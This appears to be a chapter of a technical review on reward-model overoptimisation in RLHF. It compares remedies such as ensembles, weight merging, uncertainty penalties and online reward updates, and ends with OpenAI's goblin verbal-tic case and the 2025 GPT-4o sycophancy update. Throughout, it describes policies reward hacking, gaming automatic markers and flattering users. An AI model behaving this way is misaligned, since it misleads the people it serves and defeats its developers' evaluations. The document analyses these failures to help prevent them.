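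In Coste and colleagues' simulation, the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the scores couldn't reveal an error that all the proxies inherited from the labels. The added noise didn't change this, because randomly reversed labels favour no particular style. Such noise leaves each proxy with somewhat different errors, which is the problem ensembles solve best.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and compared the policies' habits with the preference data, so they could notice a habit even when every reward model scored it highly. They also trained a separate policy to near convergence for each KL weight, whereas Coste and colleagues followed the gold score during a run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its KL distance from the initial policy.

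Coste and colleagues' reward models shared their pretraining, so they formed fine-tune ensembles, the weaker of the two kinds that Eisenstein and colleagues tested. If anything, this should have made overoptimisation harder to prevent, so the type of ensemble is unlikely to explain why Coste and colleagues' results were more optimistic. Eisenstein and colleagues' conclusion is the safer guide to training on human preferences, because their design could reveal errors that the reward models shared.

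### Cheaper ensembles

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, found that a full ensemble of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models took 4.04 times as long to score a batch as one model did. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), which proposes a competing method, calls the overhead prohibitive for large models that score responses during training. That may overstate the problem, since a training run also spends time generating responses and updating the policy, and the ensemble slows down neither. The ensemble's memory use is harder to work around than its scoring time.

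The reward models in an ensemble can share most of their network, which reduces the total number of parameters. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained one 1.3-billion-parameter model with three final layers, or heads, and used the lowest of the three scores. Each head adds only a few thousand parameters. PPO with this model reached scores similar to those of PPO with three full reward models, as measured by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

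The comparison is a fairly weak test. Ahmed and colleagues chose three members, saying that earlier work had found no gain from a fourth, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gap between three and four, and little difference between four and five. The experiment also used a gold model, so it couldn't show whether the three heads shared errors with the labels. Three heads that use the same internal representation seem especially likely to share errors, because none can use a distinction that the representation has lost.

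Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow more variety. They leave a large weight matrix frozen and train two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, so several adapters fit in little memory. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) reports that adapters alone performed poorly because the frozen model had never learned to predict rewards. Fine-tuning the shared model on part of the preference data before training the adapters fixed this. According to Fu and Xue, that paper found adapters more effective against reward hacking than separate heads. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) trains the adapters to differ from one another. The adapters still share one pretrained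 model, so they can't provide the variety that Eisenstein and colleagues got from new pretraining seeds.

### Merging several models into one

WARM, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the reward models' weights instead of their scores, producing one network that takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. Averaging the weights gives exactly the average score when the score is a simple weighted sum, but not when it comes from a deep network. For example, if the score is the product of two weights, a model with weights 1 and 3 and a model with weights 3 and 1 both give a score of 3, but the averaged model has weights 2 and 2 and gives 4. Merging therefore works best when the models' weights are close together, as they are when all the models start from the same pretrained model.

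A merged model also produces only one score, so it gives no measure of disagreement. Hahami and colleagues describe this as giving up information about uncertainty in exchange for robustness. A developer who uses WARM can approximate the mean of an ensemble, but can't take the minimum or apply a variance penalty.

UMM-RM, Fu and Xue's method, creates the variety inside one network. It copies some of the network's layers into eight "experts". One expert is always active, with a weight of 0.75, and a small router selects which of the other seven to use for each token. After the network is trained on preference data, the method averages the experts' parameters to produce an ordinary reward model. Training took about twice as long as for a single reward model, compared with four times for the ensemble. The finished model scored responses as fast as a single one.

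Fu and Xue compared UMM-RM with WARM and with four-model ensembles, using PPO and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. UMM-RM versions with four or six routed experts per token generally reached higher gold scores than the alternatives. Their gold scores still fell after peaking but stayed well above those of a single reward model. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it could share their errors.

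GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, also compared the policies' answers. The six-expert version beat the mean ensemble in 22.0 per cent of comparisons and lost 17.6 per cent, with ties in the rest. The four-expert version won 11.8 per cent and lost 17.1 per cent. UMM-RM thus performs about as well as the mean ensemble with a quarter of the scoring computation, which is useful but does not show better protection. The result also depends on the shared expert's weight. At 0.1 instead of 0.75, the proxy score rose late in training while the gold score fell.

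### Larger models

The policy-training trials in this section all used reward models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by the standards of 2026. *RewardUQ* tests Qwen3 reward models with up to 32 billion parameters, but does not train a policy with them. It compares ensembles of heads and of adapters with two methods that estimate uncertainty from a single model. Each method gives every response a range of plausible scores, and a prediction about which of two responses is better counts as confident if their ranges do not overlap. A good method makes confident predictions when they are correct and uncertain ones otherwise.

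A single model with a Bayesian final layer did best in most settings, though an ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. Ensembles of heads did much better when built on a model already trained to predict rewards than on a general language model, and *RewardUQ* suggests that most earlier work could have benefited from starting with a reward model.

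Gains on this measure shrank as the models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in the larger models. That is a concern for ensembles, because a penalty for disagreement can't protect against an error that every member makes confidently. The adapter ensembles went only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they required, so the comparison provides little evidence about larger ones.

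### Which kinds of volatility ensembles reduce

Ensembles work best against errors that vary with the random seed, because averaging cancels them. Ensembles improved results with both best-of-n and PPO. They help with distribution shift only where the models disagree about the unfamiliar text. The ensemble did nothing to prevent the policy's large shift towards lists.

Averaging the scores of an ensemble reduces brittleness when its models react differently to a rewording. If a synonym changes five scores by +0.6, −0.5, +0.1, −0.3 and +0.2, the mean changes by only 0.02. But some rewordings mislead nearly every model, as Wu and colleagues found with their "good" and "bad" comments on code. Combining the models they tested would probably not have restored the right ranking, even though those models came from several developers and had much more varied training than five seeds of one model.

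Combining reward models does not stop rankings from shifting when the mix of reward signals changes. A developer could use five reward models for helpfulness and five for safety, and get a steadier score for each. The ranking of a helpful but risky answer against a safe but unhelpful one would still depend on how much weight the developer gave to safety.

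## Trials of other remedies

An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share. Other remedies use different information, such as how typical a response is of the policy that generated it. Some lower the scores of unfamiliar responses, and others change the reward model's internal representation. Developers can also update the reward model while the policy trains, or search for exploits before training starts.

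### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Best-of-n goes wrong at large n because the highest-scoring response is often an unusual one that the reward model scores wrongly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) proposes lowering the scores of such responses. Its method, called caution, reverses curiosity, which rewards a learning agent for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. Caution is a form of *pessimism*, which means judging an uncertain option by the low end of its plausible values.

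The method starts from the early layers of the reward model, which turn a response into a list of numbers, $T(x,y)$. A small second network, the predictor $P$, learns to reproduce that list for ordinary responses from the policy. This training needs prompts but no human labels. The predictor becomes accurate on the kind of text it has seen and stays inaccurate on other text, so its error is a measure of unfamiliarity. The corrected score is

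$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues first rescale rewards and errors to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose a polished answer has a reward of 2.5 and an error of 3.0, while a plain one has a reward of 1.0 and an error of 0.5. With λ at 0.8, the polished answer scores 0.1 and the plain one 0.6, so the plain answer wins.

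The trial used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and the open reward model OASST, with n up to 512. The predictor learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table also covers two harder tests, and its last column gives the results when the method ignores the reward and picks the most familiar response.

| Accuracy (%) | Reward alone, best n | Reward alone, n = 512 | Reward with caution, n = 512 | Familiarity alone, n = 512 |
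|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution raises accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 points. The paper's headline gain of 15.5 per cent is relative and compares caution at its best n (82.6 per cent accuracy) with the reward model at n = 512. When both are used at their best n, caution's accuracy is 3.3 points higher.

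Familiarity alone (last column) nearly matches the combined score on GSM8K and beats it on both harder tests, where the reward model was doing more harm than good. Much of caution's benefit therefore seems to come from choosing a typical answer, as a majority vote does. That works when the policy is usually right or the reward model is very poor, but it would work less well where the best answer is unusual, as in creative writing.

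Familiarity has to be measured using the reward model's layers. When Yu and colleagues replaced them with a random network, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9 per cent. Larger predictors roughly halved the error on the training task but lowered accuracy by a point or two, apparently because they could also reproduce unfamiliar text.

In one of the printed examples, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the question asks for the difference between Raymond and David. The right answer is 200 − 100 = 100. The response has numbered steps and equations, but it halves David's laundry instead of Sarah's and gets 50. The reward model ranked this response first of 1,000, but with caution it dropped to 996th.

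The response contained an arithmetical mistake, but it also broke an instruction to put the final number after a row of hash signs. Yu and colleagues think the formatting error explains its low familiarity, so this example does not establish that caution detected the arithmetical mistake. A response with the same mistake and the correct ending might have kept its high rank.

Caution takes little compute, since computing the penalty takes about as much as scoring the response. However, the trial used the corrected score only for best-of-n, which chooses among responses the policy already writes, and did not train a policy on it. Training could teach a policy to write familiar-looking text that is wrong.

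### Changing what the reward model represents

Penalising unfamiliar text does not change how the reward model scores familiar text. InfoRM, a 2024 method, is instead designed to remove irrelevant information inside the reward model. It uses an *information bottleneck*, which makes the model compress each response into a representation that keeps only what helps predict preferences. InfoRM also treats outliers among these representations as a warning sign of overoptimisation.

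Compression does not separate the qualities that remain. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to make that separation explicit. Their reward is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k,\qquad \theta_k\ge 0,\quad \Phi_k\ge 0.$$

Each $\theta_k$ measures how strongly a response shows one of about a thousand learned factors, and $\Phi_k$ is the weight of that factor, which is the same for all responses. The method pushes most of these numbers towards zero. Suppose a correct plain answer has 2 units of a "correct" factor and none of a "list" factor, while a wrong answer laid out as a list has 0.5 units of "correct" and 3 of "list". With weights of 1 and 0.8, the wrong answer scores 2.9 and the correct one scores 2. If training shrinks the weight on lists to zero, the wrong answer's score falls to 0.5 and the correct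 answer's stays at 2.

The model is Bayesian in that it learns a probability distribution for each factor and weight instead of a single value. Training draws samples from these distributions and minimises

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\eta\,(\mathrm{KL}_\theta+\mathrm{KL}_\Phi),$$

where the KL terms keep the distributions close to simple starting assumptions and η, normally 0.00001, sets their weight. The extra structure costs little. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 11.86 hours instead of 11.70.

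This loss does not identify spurious factors. If the use of lists predicts the human labels, giving lists a positive weight lowers the loss, and sparsity only removes factors that contribute too little. This shows in the results on the hard subset of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, where the worse response is longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 with a standard reward model to 0.123 with the new one, but accuracy rose only from 33.6 to 36.3 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the new model still usually scored the worse response higher.

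The method did better on ordinary pairs. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 training pairs, accuracy on RewardBench was 64.5 per cent for the standard reward model, 71.2 for InfoRM and 72.5 for the new method. InfoRM had already achieved most of the improvement over the standard model.

Duan and colleagues also trained two 8-billion-parameter policies from the Llama 3 family with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the untrained policies, but their averages for the untrained policies do not match the individual scores. Averaging those scores gives the following results.

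| Average accuracy on eight benchmarks (%) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 67.5 | 62.1 |
| Standard Skywork reward | 67.5 | 62.8 |
| InfoRM | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Bayesian non-negative reward | 75.0 | 62.3 |

The first policy gained 7.5 points and the second gained 0.2, less than the second gained from the standard reward model. About 94 per cent of the first policy's total gain came from two benchmarks. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose from 32.6 to 72.0 per cent. PPO on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught it that many facts. More plausibly, it learned to give answers in a form the automatic marker accepts.

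Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers and on average preferred the policy trained with PPO on the Bayesian reward model in 51 per cent of them and the untrained model in 31 per cent. The comparison did not include a policy trained on a standard reward model, so it shows that PPO helped but not that the Bayesian reward model was the reason.

### Updating the reward during training

Distribution shift would matter less if the reward model changed along with the policy, but retraining the whole reward model at every step would take a great deal of computation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which retrains only a small part of the reward model and gives it the policy's hidden states as an additional input.

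When the policy writes a response, R2M saves the numbers from its final layer, one list for each token. The reward model reads the text and condenses it into a single list, as usual. An attention module, which picks out the relevant parts of a sequence, then uses this list to extract a second one from the policy's numbers. The final layer scores a weighted average of the two. At step $t$ of $T$, the weight on the original list is

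$$\omega(t)=\max\big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(\pi t/T),\ \Omega\big),$$

where Ω is a minimum. The reward therefore starts out depending only on the text, and the policy's internal numbers count for more as training goes on.

After each policy update, R2M treats the highest-scoring response in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It trains only the reward model's attention module and final layer on these pairs. When the policy and reward model each have 8 billion parameters, the attention module has about 34 million, or 0.4 per cent of the reward model's total. Huang and colleagues report little extra memory use or running time.

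This design is weak because the new labels come from the reward model itself. If the reward model overrates answers that open with "Great question!", such an answer will often score highest in its group, and the update will strengthen the preference for that opening. R2M also adds a loss term that widens the gaps between scores in a group. Huang and colleagues argue that random noise in this term averages out. They are right about noise that favours no particular style, but an error that repeatedly favours the same style does not average out.

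The results are still better than one would expect from this objection. Huang and colleagues trained the policies on UltraFeedback prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the policies trained with GRPO.

| Policy | Before training (%) | Fixed reward model (%) | Only the final layer updated (%) | R2M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
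| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.5 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 25.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 22.9 | 29.5 | 32.0 | 35.6 |

R2M also raised the win rate of a Pythia-2.8B policy on Reddit summaries from 75.2 to 81.0 per cent. Longer answers did not cause the gains. The LLaMA policy's answers were shorter with R2M, averaging 2,011 characters compared with 2,216 with the fixed reward model.

A control experiment supports the claim that the policy's internal numbers carry useful information. Huang and colleagues replaced these numbers with random noise of the same mean and variance. They trained the policy with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. The LLaMA policy's win rate was 34.5 per cent with the real numbers, 28.4 per cent with a fixed reward model and 25.4 per cent with noise.

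Their argument from the training curves is weaker. Reward and KL divergence both rose further under R2M, which they interpret as more effective training. But overoptimisation can also raise both, and R2M had changed the reward model that produced the scores. The win rates are better evidence because they did not come from the reward model used in training.

### Searching for exploits in advance

Developers can also look for the reward model's errors before a policy learns to exploit them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and aims to detect and reduce reward hacking. In general, developers search for low-quality responses that the reward model scores highly. They can then add these to the preference data as rejected responses, or train a detector that withholds reward from similar ones.

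This kind of search can find errors that nobody thought to list, but its success depends on covering the outputs the policy will produce during training. The Qwen process reward model, for example, withstood Tiwari and colleagues' search for high-scoring strings, but a policy trained against it still exploited it. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. When an audit does find an exploit, developers have a specific flaw to fix, but the policy may then learn a different exploit.

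### When one bias replaces another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study the problem named in the title, in which developers suppress one bias and training shifts the policy towards another that the reward model also favours. Their criticism covers mechanistic reward shaping, which several of them had proposed earlier.

Their main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

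$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

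The third measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

The experiment is good evidence that the length penalty caused the damage, because policies trained without it stayed at the original model's level of confidence and accuracy. Why it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence, which is known to raise reward models' scores. But hedges make a response longer, and so do the steps that help a model to recall a fact, so a length penalty could raise confidence and lower accuracy even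 if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores. Training another policy on the length penalty alone would help to separate the two explanations.

Sycophancy is another bias that could replace length bias. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the prompt, responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could favour them. This is only a correlation, however, and sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

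### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of a correction by how the optimised policy's true quality changes and whether the policy has shifted on any spurious feature that the correction did not target.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay put | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No real effect | Neutral substitution |
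| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for full success. Answers improve overall because the new bias does less harm than the original, but the next round of training can still amplify the new bias. Another class covers corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to design them. For example, a correction for length might succeed if developers estimate the bias from human judgements but fail if they estimate it from a language model's.

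### Why a reward model can pass the test and still fail

A typical correction measures how strongly the reward depends on a feature in a fixed dataset and subtracts that amount. If each additional hundred words adds 0.3 to the score, the correction subtracts 0.3 per hundred words. The dependence in that dataset is then zero by construction, so testing for it there again adds no information. But the policy will write different text, in which length, confidence and quality may correlate differently.

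In an invented example with three answers, the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of a long answer and 0.4 to the score of a confident one, and a correction removes the length bonus.

| Answer | Quality | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, hedged | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| B: short, confident | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C: short, hedged | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Suppose one reference policy writes A and B equally often, and another writes A and C equally often. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, optimising either policy against the original reward model makes it write A 98 per cent of the time. After the correction, the first policy instead writes B 73 per cent of the time, a harmful substitution that lowers its average quality from 0.99 to 0.78. The same correction succeeds with the second policy, which writes C 73 per cent of the time and improves in average quality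 from 1.00 to 1.07.

Testing the reward model on a fixed set containing A, B and C gives the same result in both cases. Knowing the true quality of all three answers would not help, because the outcome depends on which ones the policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four reference policies that have identical values for every possible score on the fixed data but lead to different outcomes, namely success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection.

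The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. Its proof also changes the reference policy while keeping the test data fixed, so it does not cover tests on responses sampled from the reference policy. A developer with enough of those responses and accurate quality ratings could estimate what training would do by reweighting the responses with the exponential formula. This is difficult in practice because the responses that dominate after strong optimisation may hardly appear in the sample.

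Ranking accuracy also does not measure changes in the scale of the rewards, which act like changes in the KL penalty. If a correction shrinks the rewards, the policy may look less biased only because training has changed it less. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the reward scale before and after a correction.

### A test with at least two starting policies

The proposed test uses the corrected reward model in best-of-n sampling or a short PPO or GRPO run, then examines the resulting responses. It uses at least two fixed reference policies from different model families, because a correction can succeed with one and fail with another. It measures correctness as well as features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

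Lamparth and colleagues prove that the changes in true quality and in the spurious features are enough to identify the class of outcome. This is nearly true by definition, since those changes define the classes. The theorem assumes true quality is known, but measuring it is still the hard part.

By this standard, the published evidence is thin. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish a successful correction. In five of the papers, quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track a stated set of other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of the resulting policies.

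They also retested two published corrections on five reward models with best-of-n. The first was the length correction that almost eliminated the pooled correlation between length and reward. After this correction, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers among those to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On school mathematics, all five favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four newer ones did so more strongly than before. The second correction, mechanistic reward shaping, improved quality with four of the five reward models.

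### The remedies judged by this standard

Unlike many of the surveyed papers, the trials of caution, the Bayesian reward model and R2M all examined responses after optimisation, but their main results still leave gaps.

| Remedy | Optimisation | Starting policies | Measures of the resulting responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Best-of-n | One | Accuracy |
| Bayesian non-negative reward | PPO | Two, both from the Llama 3 family | Accuracy, preference |
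| R2M | GRPO and RLOO | Three, from different families | Preference, length |

R2M comes closest. It improved results with Qwen, LLaMA and Pythia policies, though Pythia was tested on a different task. Answers were also shorter than with a fixed reward model. The trials did not measure confidence or sycophancy, so the gains could reflect a successful correction or could come partly from increases in those biases. This matters particularly for R2M because it learns from its own rankings and could strengthen a bias that does not show up in win rates.

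Duan and colleagues' results with the Bayesian reward model show why it is useful to train a second policy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved substantially on average, but the other policy gained almost nothing overall, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, fell from 72.5 to 60.7 per cent. The researchers measured length bias in the reward model's scores, but this does not show how the policies' own answers changed.

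The most useful additional test of caution would use a policy from another family and questions whose typical answers are often wrong. It could show whether caution replaces a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for conventional ones. The test should also record the answers' confidence, since a familiar-looking answer can be a common misconception stated with complete confidence.

Even a full test covers only the features someone chose to measure. Tracking length, confidence and sycophancy might not have revealed the shift towards lists that persisted when Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles.

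## Two cases from deployed ChatGPT models

OpenAI has published two accounts of reward errors that affected ChatGPT users. In one, successive models mentioned goblins more and more often. In the other, an update made GPT-4o flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company's standard evaluations revealed neither problem.

### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

The goblins usually appeared in metaphors. One example in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) calls ovens "filthy little goblins".

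*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a training reward. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to check its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and those of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

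A rise of 175 per cent means 2.75 times as many mentions. Many people would notice a rise from 1 to 2.75 mentions per 100 responses, but few would if it were per 100,000. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, though it says the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time.

The habit grew much stronger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, each with its own system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation). Under the "Nerdy" prompt, the model was to act as a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

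This concentration doesn't show that training caused the goblins, because a prompt for playful language would probably produce some even in a model that was never rewarded for them.

### Comparing responses to the same task

OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for responses to the same task that contained neither. For example, a model might write eight answers to a question about memory leaks. If the two that mention goblins have an average reward of 0.7 and the other six average 0.6, the subject of the question can't explain the difference, because all eight answer the same question. Pooling different tasks would weaken the comparison, as it weakened the style correlations that Fein and colleagues measured.

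The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit. It tended to score responses with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that fits is 21, with 16 showing the effect. With 21 datasets, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 75 tries if creature words had no effect on the reward. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because OpenAI picked out the reward that looked most suspicious and the datasets may not be independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

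The percentage is a share of datasets, so it does not show how large the bonus was. The audit also can't separate the effect of the creature words from the effect of whatever came with them. A response that mentioned a goblin may well have contained other jokes, and this reward was supposed to favour jokes. OpenAI could have measured the effect of the word alone by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same responses and scoring them again, but it reports no such test.

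### A marker in place of playfulness

If the word "goblin" itself raised the reward, its use is close to stylistic mimicry. Playful writing requires some judgement about the subject and the reader, but "little goblin" fits almost anything that misbehaves, from an oven to a line of code. A policy can therefore add the phrase to thousands of different answers without exercising that judgement, and be rewarded for a marker of playfulness whether or not the answers are playful.

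The reward may have been right about each individual answer. OpenAI itself says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless, even charming, and a person rating one answer at a time might agree. But a joke gets worse with repetition. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that identifying a tic takes repeated observations, either across comparable conversations or within a long one. A reward that scores every response separately doesn't penalise using the same joke in a million other conversations, so it could produce the habit even if its scores matched people's ratings perfectly.

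### How the habit spread and survived

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. To find out whether the habit was transferring, staff tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. This pattern can therefore arise if training raises the raw score of "goblin" by the same amount in every context. Adding 1.6, for example, would multiply the odds of the word by $e^{1.6}$, or about five. If the word had appeared once in 1,000 places under the Nerdy prompt, it would then appear about once in 200. If it had appeared once in 100,000 places elsewhere, it would then appear about once in 20,000.

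The figures for released models are less uniform. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, goblin mentions in OpenAI's chart rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881 per cent under Nerdy, 737 per cent under Quirky and 265 per cent under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. Those releases differed in many ways, and instructions to be efficient probably suppress all metaphors. Even so, the chart suggests that a uniform shift explains only part of the change. The parallel rise during training could also have occurred because some reward applied to all prompts favoured creature words as well.

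OpenAI describes a second route, through reused data. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often, its responses go into the data for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model becomes still more likely to produce it. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's responses mention goblins, but 2 per cent of the high-scoring responses the developer selects for reuse do. A model that learns to copy the selected responses will mention goblins 2 per cent of the time. If each round of selection doubles the share, it reaches 8 per cent after two more rounds.

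The KL penalty does little to prevent such a loop if the reference policy is the fine-tuned model, because that model already writes about goblins.

GPT-5.5 kept the habit because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and staff identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as further tics. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. It is unclear how much of the habit came from the reused data, because OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 was also trained on the Nerdy reward.

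OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it also added an instruction never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer objects that this instruction doesn't fix the root cause. That is fair for GPT-5.5, but removing the reward and filtering the data do address the cause for later models, if OpenAI identified it correctly.

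The Nerdy reward may not have been the only cause. Gizmodo reported that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, and OpenAI accepts that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1. ChatGPT did not offer a Nerdy personality a year earlier. At the end of April 2025, OpenAI was still promising in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that users would be able to choose from several default personalities. The reward may therefore have amplified an existing pattern.

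### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI made that promise while apologising for a more serious failure. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from user feedback and internal signals that the model was too eager to please. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began fully rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

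In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory, fresher data and other adjustments. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

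Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how several harmless changes can together cause harm. In it, the total reward for an honest answer starts 0.6 higher than for a flattering one, and the reference policy writes both equally often. Three changes each raise the relative reward of the flattering answer by 0.25. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal policy behaves as follows.

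| Changes made | Lead of the honest answer | Share of flattering answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| One | 0.35 | 3 |
| Two | 0.10 | 27 |
| All three | −0.15 | 82 |

A developer who tested each change alone would find at most 3 per cent of answers flattering. But OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, so an explanation of the failure must account for those tests too.

### Why the tests looked good

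The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, but no evaluation used in launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process.

A model can become more agreeable without doing worse on standard benchmarks. Wu, Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five language models to sound warmer. The models then affirmed false beliefs more often, and their error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

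The A/B test gave the new model to a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. These users seemed to like it. But the new reward also came from thumbs ratings, so the test shared that reward's errors, just as a gold reward model can share errors with a proxy. If people tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model will score better in both training and testing.

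People do seem to have this tendency. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Advice that validated people's conduct in a conflict made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they preferred and trusted the validating assistants more. Thumbs-up feedback would record that preference but not the damage to the relationship.

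Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the new model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

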